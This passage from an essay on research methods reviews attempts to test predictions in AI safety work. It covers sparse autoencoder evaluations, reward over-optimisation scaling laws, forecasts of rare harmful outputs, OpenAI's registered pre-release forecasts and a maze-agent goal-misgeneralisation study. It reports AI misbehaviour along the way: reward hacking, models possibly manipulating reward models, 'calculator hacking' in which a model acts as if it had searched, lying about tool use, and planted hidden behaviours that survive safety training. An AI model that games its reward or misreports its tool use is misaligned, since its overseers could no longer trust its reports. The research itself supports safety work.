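Bricken and colleagues tested the first prediction on two language models that differed only in their random seed. They trained an SAE on each and matched every feature to the one from the other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. They took this as evidence that the features exist beyond a single model.

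Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, gave the theory what should have been an easier test. They used the same network and the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed of the SAE. They then paired up the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, for both the direction that detects the feature and the one that writes it back. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

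SAEs trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their roughly 33,000 features, and those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent of 131,000. Among nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. The overlap was smaller for larger SAEs. It was greater for SAEs with the original sparsity penalty than for TopK ones, which may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller SAEs reported overlap above 90 per cent.

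Nobody had set a threshold for success in advance, so people can interpret 42 per cent as a success or a failure. Random directions in a space this large would almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so the SAEs must be picking up some real structure in the activations. But a complete list of a network's features should not depend on the SAE's random seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations, but that people should not treat its features as the ones the model uses.

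### High scores from random networks

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to describe them and score the descriptions. One model writes a short description of a feature, such as "terms related to measurements", based on passages that strongly activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

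Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a network has to learn anything to get a high automated interpretability score. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the randomized models. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the scores were at least somewhat informative.

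The team had expected SAEs on random networks to find only simple features, and a further measurement supported this. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random networks they mostly kept responding to one or a few. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-word features, such as one for "file", in their one-layer model with random weights. Such a feature is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even though the network has learned nothing.

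Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values. The table gives some of their results, with one SAE design in the first row and another in the remaining rows. A dash marks a figure not given in the paper's main discussion.

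| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near a random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how close the near-random SAEs come to the trained ones, but the near-random SAEs could still learn a good deal. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, while a direction that stays within the limit can reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. With completely fixed directions, reconstruction and editing were clearly worse, and only the test of recognising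 concepts showed no difference. With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

### Grading without reading the explanation

The grading has another weakness, which Chen (2026) describes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. In a common version called fuzzing, the grader sees passages with some tokens marked and has to say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined the stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The program that prepared the passages had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples but only 1.9 in the right ones. A rule that ignored the explanation and counted marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time, giving equal weight to right and wrong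 examples, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the explanations.

That rule required the number of marks on the wrong examples as an input. Chen then found a version that calculated this number from the marks. Because he had found it by looking at the data, he froze it and preregistered a test on 500 new features. It scored 90.2 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models. There were too few stored results on Gemma, a newer model, to settle the comparison there.

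This does not show that the graders use the shortcut. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, the score of the one stored grader he tested stayed the same. He also did not find that published rankings of SAEs were wrong. In a separate test, a commercial model used the explanations to predict the features' activity on ordinary passages. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it read the right explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them, so the explanations carry information. He proposes to count a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation and the score from a shuffled explanation does not. This would make a good validity check for any prediction about explanation scores.

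### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features could identify prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm. They compared the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected the probe to do at least as well on familiar prompts. But they thought a few SAE features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a small number of meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

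The team trained both kinds of probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. It tested them on 3,850 other prompts from different datasets, with different jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals). Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as ones that quoted a dangerous request but only asked for synonyms of its key words.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning a 99.9% chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted for good SAEs. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered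 performance by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones, so the SAE had evidently lost information that mattered for the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues listed possible reasons for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case using few features gives no protection against the accidental ones. They say they are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should perform better. The prediction therefore depended on auxiliary assumptions that nobody had examined beforehand, and its failure is weaker evidence about superposition than about whether current SAEs are useful for this kind of task.

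Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary ones on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. Results on steering, which means altering a model's activations to push its output towards some concept, are more mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a benchmark by Wu and colleagues as a negative result. In earlier work by Google DeepMind, a single SAE feature for anger steered a model better than an existing method, but the results for weddings were less clear.

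### Four responses

In their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. They distinguish ambitious research, which aims to understand a network completely, from pragmatic research, which judges methods by how much they help with safety tasks. Many SAE researchers have moved from ambitious towards pragmatic research.

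| Response | What becomes of the original claim | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Work on other methods | Researchers stop relying on it | None |
| Use SAEs for discovery | A partial list is good enough | SAEs will reveal things that nobody was looking for |
| Look for shared subspaces | Groups of features replace single ones | Features that differ between seeds will still span the same subspaces |
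| Improve the design | It stands, and current SAEs are at fault | A known fault will become rarer |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once named larger SAEs and basic research on SAEs as its two main goals. After the harmful-intent results, it gave this work lower priority and turned to other subjects, such as the differences between related models. Smith and colleagues say that their own experiment would not have justified the change by itself, but several other groups had also found negative results. They might return to SAEs if the method improves. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also allows that SAEs may improve, but says they should be judged on useful tasks against simple methods.

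The argument for using SAEs for discovery is that they may turn up something unexpected, while a linear probe can only find what someone has labelled. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, only when the encoded data were ordinary text. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only their harmless examples contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports using simpler methods to find similar faults. Supporters of SAEs could test their claim by planting faults in datasets and preregistering a prediction of how many more faults people will find with an SAE than without one.

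In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that differ between seeds reflect subspaces that the seeds share. Many pairs of directions define the same plane, so two SAEs can find the same plane and still disagree about every feature in it. They also found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. The shared-subspace result is progress in Lakatos's sense, since the subspaces could have differed too, although the prediction and the result were published together. Accepting it also means giving up the idea that each feature in an SAE has its own meaning.

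Improved SAE designs target particular faults, such as feature absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with L may fail to respond to "lion" because a more specific lion feature responds instead. Smith and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE made absorption much less common. This was a clear goal that the design could have failed to meet, but fixing one fault does not show that an SAE finds the right features.

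Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while Matryoshka and two other designs recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones, although every design reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance. If SAEs trained on real models behave similarly, finding no signs of deception in one is weak evidence that the model never deceives, because a model that rarely deceives anyone would rarely activate the feature, and the SAE could miss it.

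## Forecasting reward over-optimisation and rare unsafe outputs

A developer can also forecast unsafe behaviour from a model's outputs, without identifying the features behind it. Researchers have tried to quantify how far they can train a model against an imperfect measure of quality before the model gets worse, and how often a model that behaved well in testing will misbehave in use.

### Training against an imperfect score

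To train a language model to give answers people like, developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is imperfect, so it gives high scores to some answers that people would dislike, and a language model optimised hard enough for the score will produce them. The true quality of its answers first rises and then falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

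At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the true reward.

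They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. The team measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised and original models give every answer the same probability, and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

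best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted for each proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

The true reward R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it means α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain is βd. The table shows best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, which puts the peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers.

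| Answers (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to locate because α/β is in an exponent. If α/β is 3, the peak is at d = 7.4, and if it is 3.3, the peak is at d = 10.

### The part of the curve that came first

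Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. They report that the formula extrapolated accurately and call this "a true advance prediction". The test was less demanding than the 60-fold increase in n suggests, because d rose by only about 30 per cent. The prediction could still have failed if the true reward had levelled off or collapsed. As with DeepMind's Chinchilla prediction, the only evidence that the formula came first is the team's own account.

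The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The team chose it after seeing the curves, then fitted it to the early part of each curve and extended it to the rest. But they had already used how well formulas extrapolated in this way to choose between them. For example, they rejected a version with log(1 + d) in place of log d because it extrapolated much worse, even though it would have removed an impossible infinite slope at d = 0.

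They also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, and left out two very small reward models that did little better than chance and did not fit the trend. Excluding reward models that have learned almost nothing is sensible, but the rule for excluding them should have been fixed beforehand. They thought a larger language model might over-optimise sooner, but models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

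For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly with proxy size, so a developer could predict the peak for a proxy before training it. But Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Safety researchers worry most about that case, and the experiments could not cover it.

### Other training methods and newer models

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Because the formula was not designed for these methods, the fit is some evidence that it describes something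 general, although its constants were fitted to the same results.

Gao's team also used the formula to predict how much it would help to retrain the reward model during optimisation. Retraining in k equal stages should add a gain of βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which retraining did slow over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. This agrees with the shape of the prediction but does not test the size of the predicted gain.

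Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the true reward rises in proportion to d. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is then typically about σ√(2 log n) above average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n, so the gain is about σ√2 × d. But a reward model trained on M comparisons has seen at most 2M answers, which limits how good an answer it can identify. They prove that the gain cannot exceed

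σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve proportional to √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than curves proportional to M or √M. On this curve, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 35 per cent, and doubling the gain obtained with 1,000 would take about a trillion comparisons. The derivation gives a ceiling on the true reward but not how steeply it falls after the peak, so developers still have to fit β. As in the earlier studies, the true reward came from a model rather than from people.

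### Estimating the worst prompt

Over-optimisation shows up in the average quality of a model's answers, but other failures are so rare that a test may contain none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast these failures, using the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A developer can estimate p by sampling many answers or, for a particular harmful sentence, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token.

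They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and rank the prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that for the highest scores

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The forecast for n prompts is the score that one prompt in n should exceed. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks log p by a constant factor.

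Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest has one in 10,000. The logarithm (base 10) has gone from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. The last column shows the forecasts if the riskiest test prompt had a probability of one in 30,000 instead. (For simplicity, both lines go through two points instead of ten.)

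| Number of prompts | Probability for the riskiest | If the second measurement is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.22% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 0.32% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% | 1.4% |

A threefold change in one measurement changes the forecasts about fivefold. The risk from all the prompts together is larger than the risk from the worst one. If the first line describes the riskiest 1 per cent of prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer across 100,000 prompts is about 10 per cent.

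Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them on 10,000 to 90,000 others, extrapolating by up to almost three orders of magnitude. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Many of these large errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

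The method forecast how many prompts would exceed a given risk level with errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. It underestimated the riskiest prompt 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. For safety, it is better to overestimate risk than to underestimate it.

### Prompts that the test did not contain

All these forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly assigned 30 per cent of 7,725 prompts at random to the test and the rest to a simulated deployment. The prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request in the simulated deployment would also have appeared in the test, worded differently.

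The forecast can be too low when real users try a rare trick that the test misses. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of including no such prompt, and the ten highest scores would then give no sign of the trick. A deployment with a million prompts would include about 100 such prompts and produce about 50 harmful answers, although the forecast in the table gives even the riskiest prompt only a 6.5 per cent chance of producing one.

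Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that such failures occur with real prompts. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

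They also separate three sources of error. Random variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the errors that Jones and colleagues saw. A curve in what should be a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low, and a kind of prompt missing from the test makes it too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities in Jones's method. These would reduce the random error but would not reveal a missing kind of prompt.

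Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But when they removed a safeguard from the training, the forecast improved because the model became less safe, with the highest probability of a leak rising from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

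### OpenAI's registered forecasts

None of the forecasts above were publicly recorded before the results were known. OpenAI did register some for GPT-5.4, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' past conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply at a random point in each. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The resulting rates served as forecasts of how often each kind would occur in ChatGPT after release.

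The team registered its forecasts with the Open Science Framework on 6 March 2026, before the release. It replaced them on 20 April, after improving the simulation, and reports that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The main hypothesis was that these forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, but they did not. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. In Meehl's terms, the old rates were background knowledge, and the forecasts added nothing to it overall. The forecasts did beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

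A second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts, was supported at first (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in the rival forecasts, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. The team no longer treats this result as confirmatory. It also found that it had copied one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had favoured its own method. Because the original forecasts and scoring rules were on record, readers can see how much each correction mattered.

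The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Large errors remained when they repeated the simulation with GPT-5.4's own conversations, so a change in what users asked could not explain them. Without the differences in set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This explanation was developed after the results were known, but the team says it has since fixed the main fault, so registered forecasts for a later model could test it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company now uses the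 method in its safety reviews.

The choice of prompts matters more when they come from another source. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the actual rates. But for the six categories most relevant to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. Few people used ChatGPT for such tasks when WildChat was collected.

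### Misbehaviour and model size

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied how safety problems change as models grow. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, they fitted trends to 255 models and found that risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial risks did not. They did not present these trends as registered forecasts.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, registered two studies of how much compute it takes to correct a behaviour. If this compute grows as N^α, where N is the number of parameters, an α below 1 means that it grows more slowly than model size. Canale fixed the analysis and a decision rule in advance, but not an expected value for α. Under the rule, compute counts as growing more slowly than model size only if the whole uncertainty interval for α is below 0.9, and faster only if the whole interval is above 1.1. The table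 gives results for Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

| Behaviour corrected | Exponent α | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper |
| Stating risky preferences, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper |
| Agreeing with the user's views | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| A planted hidden behaviour, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |

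The hidden behaviour survived safety training in four of the five models when its trigger was unknown, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

Canale then registered a replication of the first two rows on another model family, Qwen3, using the same code and rule. Either verdict could have changed, but both held, though the one for risky preferences depended on the smallest model. But the exponents seem to rise with model size. For risky preferences, α was 0.48 across all the Qwen2.5 models and 0.71 for those with at least 3 billion parameters, and a curved fit put it at about 1 for the largest. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore make the large ones look easier to correct than they are.

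### How narrow a forecast must be

The tolerance a developer needs depends on the decision. For over-optimisation it can be wide, because the true reward is nearly flat around its peak. By Gao's formulas, going 20 per cent past the best d loses only 4 per cent of the gain with best-of-n and 2 per cent with reinforcement learning. A developer could register the stopping point with a 20 per cent tolerance and check it with a few longer runs.

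Whether a forecast of the rate of a harmful behaviour is accurate enough to be useful depends on how close it is to the limit. Suppose a developer will release a model only if some behaviour appears in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 replies, and it trusts its forecasts to within a factor of five. It can release the model if the forecast is below 2 per 100,000 and should hold it back if the forecast is above 50. In between, it needs better evidence. Calculator hacking had a forecast of 1.7 and would have passed, although its actual rate was more than three times the limit. Allowing for a 21-fold error would mean requiring a forecast below about 0.5. Of the nine kinds of banned content for which OpenAI had a rival forecast, the lowest forecast was 1.3, so none would have passed. At this limit, accuracy to within a factor of five is enough to be useful, but OpenAI's method does not yet reliably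 achieve it.

OpenAI's registration had no such tolerance. Its test was whether the simulation beat other forecasts, and a forecast can do that and still be too inaccurate to use. Its scoring rule also gave most weight to common behaviours. The simulation forecast 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies when the rate was 63.4, and it lost several times as much for that error as it gained from a better forecast for extremism, which is rarer. For a release decision, the developer could instead register an upper limit for each behaviour, set so that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of staying below it. Any limit above the release threshold would count as a failure to show that the model is safe.

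Forecasting severe behaviours requires far more precision than any of these methods has shown. OpenAI also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies, and found none that did. But a behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise criticises deployment simulation for losing resolution when events are rare enough.

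If a developer wants at most a 1 per cent chance of any catastrophic reply in a billion, the rate of such replies must be below one in 100 billion. After a million test replies without a failure, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, a bound 300,000 times too high. Extreme-value forecasts could in principle cover that gap, but it is several hundred times wider than the range over which Jones and colleagues tested theirs.

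## Safety findings that people were asked to predict

Forecasts of unsafe behaviour can also come from people's judgement. Researchers often have expectations that they have never turned into a formula, and these can only be captured by asking before they see the result. In 2023, Alex Turner's team invited readers to put probabilities on the findings of a study of a maze-solving network. In 2025, the team that discovered emergent misalignment asked researchers to rate how surprising various results would be, without telling them which ones it had found.

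### A mouse trained to find cheese

The network in Turner's study controls a mouse in a maze. Lauro Langosco's group had trained it by rewarding it whenever the mouse reached a piece of cheese. The mouse always started in the bottom-left corner, and during training the cheese was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so heading for the top right earned much the same reward as heading for the cheese. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top right instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.

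Turner's team studied the network using shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several drives, or shards, each strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward. The mouse might have a cheese shard and a top-right shard that compete for control. The main rival view is that a capable agent plans towards a single fixed objective. If shard theory is right, researchers may be able to weaken one drive without damaging the others.

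### The questionnaire

Turner published the questions under his forum name, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The team had finished its first experiments but had not released the results, which he promised to share whatever they were. Many questions were about decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. The table gives the range of probabilities that commenters gave for some questions.

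| Statement | Probabilities given | Published finding |
|---|---|---|
| Edits can make the mouse reach the cheese 50% less often, with at most a 25% fall in visits to the corner | 85–92% | One edit cut the median chance of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 |
| The same, but 99% less often | 25–60% | As above |
| A simple linear probe halfway through the network can locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60–80% | 11 of 128 channels track the cheese |
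| In 75% of mazes, hand-editing at most 0.01% of activations can easily send the mouse to a range of places | 1–40% | Changing one activation in 32,768 often works, but not for every place |
| The network plans towards a single objective | 0.5–80% | The team concluded that it has several goals |

Only a handful of people answered, and one of them had already discussed the results with the team. Of the statements in the table, they disagreed most about the one on the single objective. Someone who had studied a similar agent gave that statement a probability of 80 per cent.

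### Which edits worked

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. To make the mouse ignore the cheese, they recorded the network's activations with the cheese present and with it removed, and subtracted the difference while the mouse moved through the maze. The figure for the first step at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, a reduction of 96 per cent, which would meet the 50, 70 and 90 per cent thresholds but not the 99 per cent one. However, the question was about how often the mouse reaches the cheese, so the answers can't be scored exactly.

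The team could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one of the cheese-tracking channels to a large positive value. This is 0.003 per cent of the layer's activations, well below the lowest threshold in the questionnaire. Mini and colleagues did not report the share of mazes in which this worked. They reported the average probability of a correct step towards the target, which was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time, although it could make a mistake and still arrive. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the team had evidently not found all the relevant circuits.

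To check what the eleven channels do, the team replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at a decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, as the team had hypothesised, but they also carry some other information.

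Later studies give mixed evidence on how far this generalises. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found channels later in the same network that indicate which way to go, and that often point to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* looked for specialised channels in another agent and did not find them.

### The distance that shard theory predicted

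The question about distance was the most useful one for testing shard theory. If an agent assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner and prefers earlier rewards, its choice between them should depend only on how many steps away each is. Turner expected, based on shard theory, that straight-line distance would also matter, because cheese that looks close resembles the cheese in training. Before the project began, he proposed testing this.

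The team first reported four influences on the mouse's choice, including this one. Peli Grietzer then analysed them more carefully, using 5,239 mazes with a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time.

| Distance | Accuracy without it | Effect in 13 other versions of the regression |
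|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | 75.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | Negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

The last column covers networks trained with differently sized cheese regions, including the original. A negative effect means that a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese. Shard theory had predicted the effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese, but the support for it is weak. When Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, leaving this distance out did not reduce the accuracy.

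The fourth influence was a statistical artefact. The mouse had seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the top-right region, the opposite of what the team expected. But the distances are strongly correlated, which can make a regression give one of them the wrong sign. On its own, this distance predicted the mouse's choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

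Even a clear effect of straight-line distance would not have been strong evidence for shard theory, because some commenters on the questionnaire expected it without appealing to the theory. One gave it a 70 per cent chance. Another, who had talked to the team about its results, thought that straight-line distance mattered rather than distance through the maze. Grietzer also describes a simple agent with fixed values that might explain the two well-supported effects. The agent gains more the closer it is to the top right, gains a fixed amount from the cheese, and does not take into account that reaching the cheese ends the game.

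A sharper test came up in the discussion of Grietzer's analysis, where a sceptic predicted that an agent trained with DreamerV3, a stronger method, would reach the cheese more often in test mazes. Turner replied that he would be somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99. The sceptic offered to bet at even odds that it would exceed 90. But Turner thought the result would make little difference to shard theory as applied to language models, and they ended the exchange without running the experiment.

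### Questions that the team would judge itself

Two of the questions began "We will conclude that". One was whether the team would conclude that the network combines a part that pursues cheese with a part that pursues the corner. Answering it meant predicting the team's opinion, and a team that already favours shard theory is more likely to reach that conclusion. A commenter who gave probabilities for most of the other questions answered these two with "conclude what you want%", and answered the question of whether the network has several goals with "depends on your definition%".

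Another commenter pointed out that people can easily keep their favourite assumptions after a wrong prediction, and suggested that they record what they would expect if each assumption were true and if it were false. That would have shown which answers counted against shard theory. The questionnaire had numerical thresholds but no stated result that would falsify the theory.

Turner promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, but it does not seem to have appeared. He published a few of his forecasts with the results. Early in the project, he put the chance that adding or subtracting activations could quickly change a language model's values at 60 per cent. He lowered this to 35 per cent when similar edits failed in the maze network, then raised it to 65 per cent after further results. In 2024 he called the general idea his most successful prediction ever. Researchers have since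 steered language models in this way, but he had not specified how large a change would count as success. He also admits he forgot to record a prediction before trying the single-activation edit, which was probably the study's most striking result.

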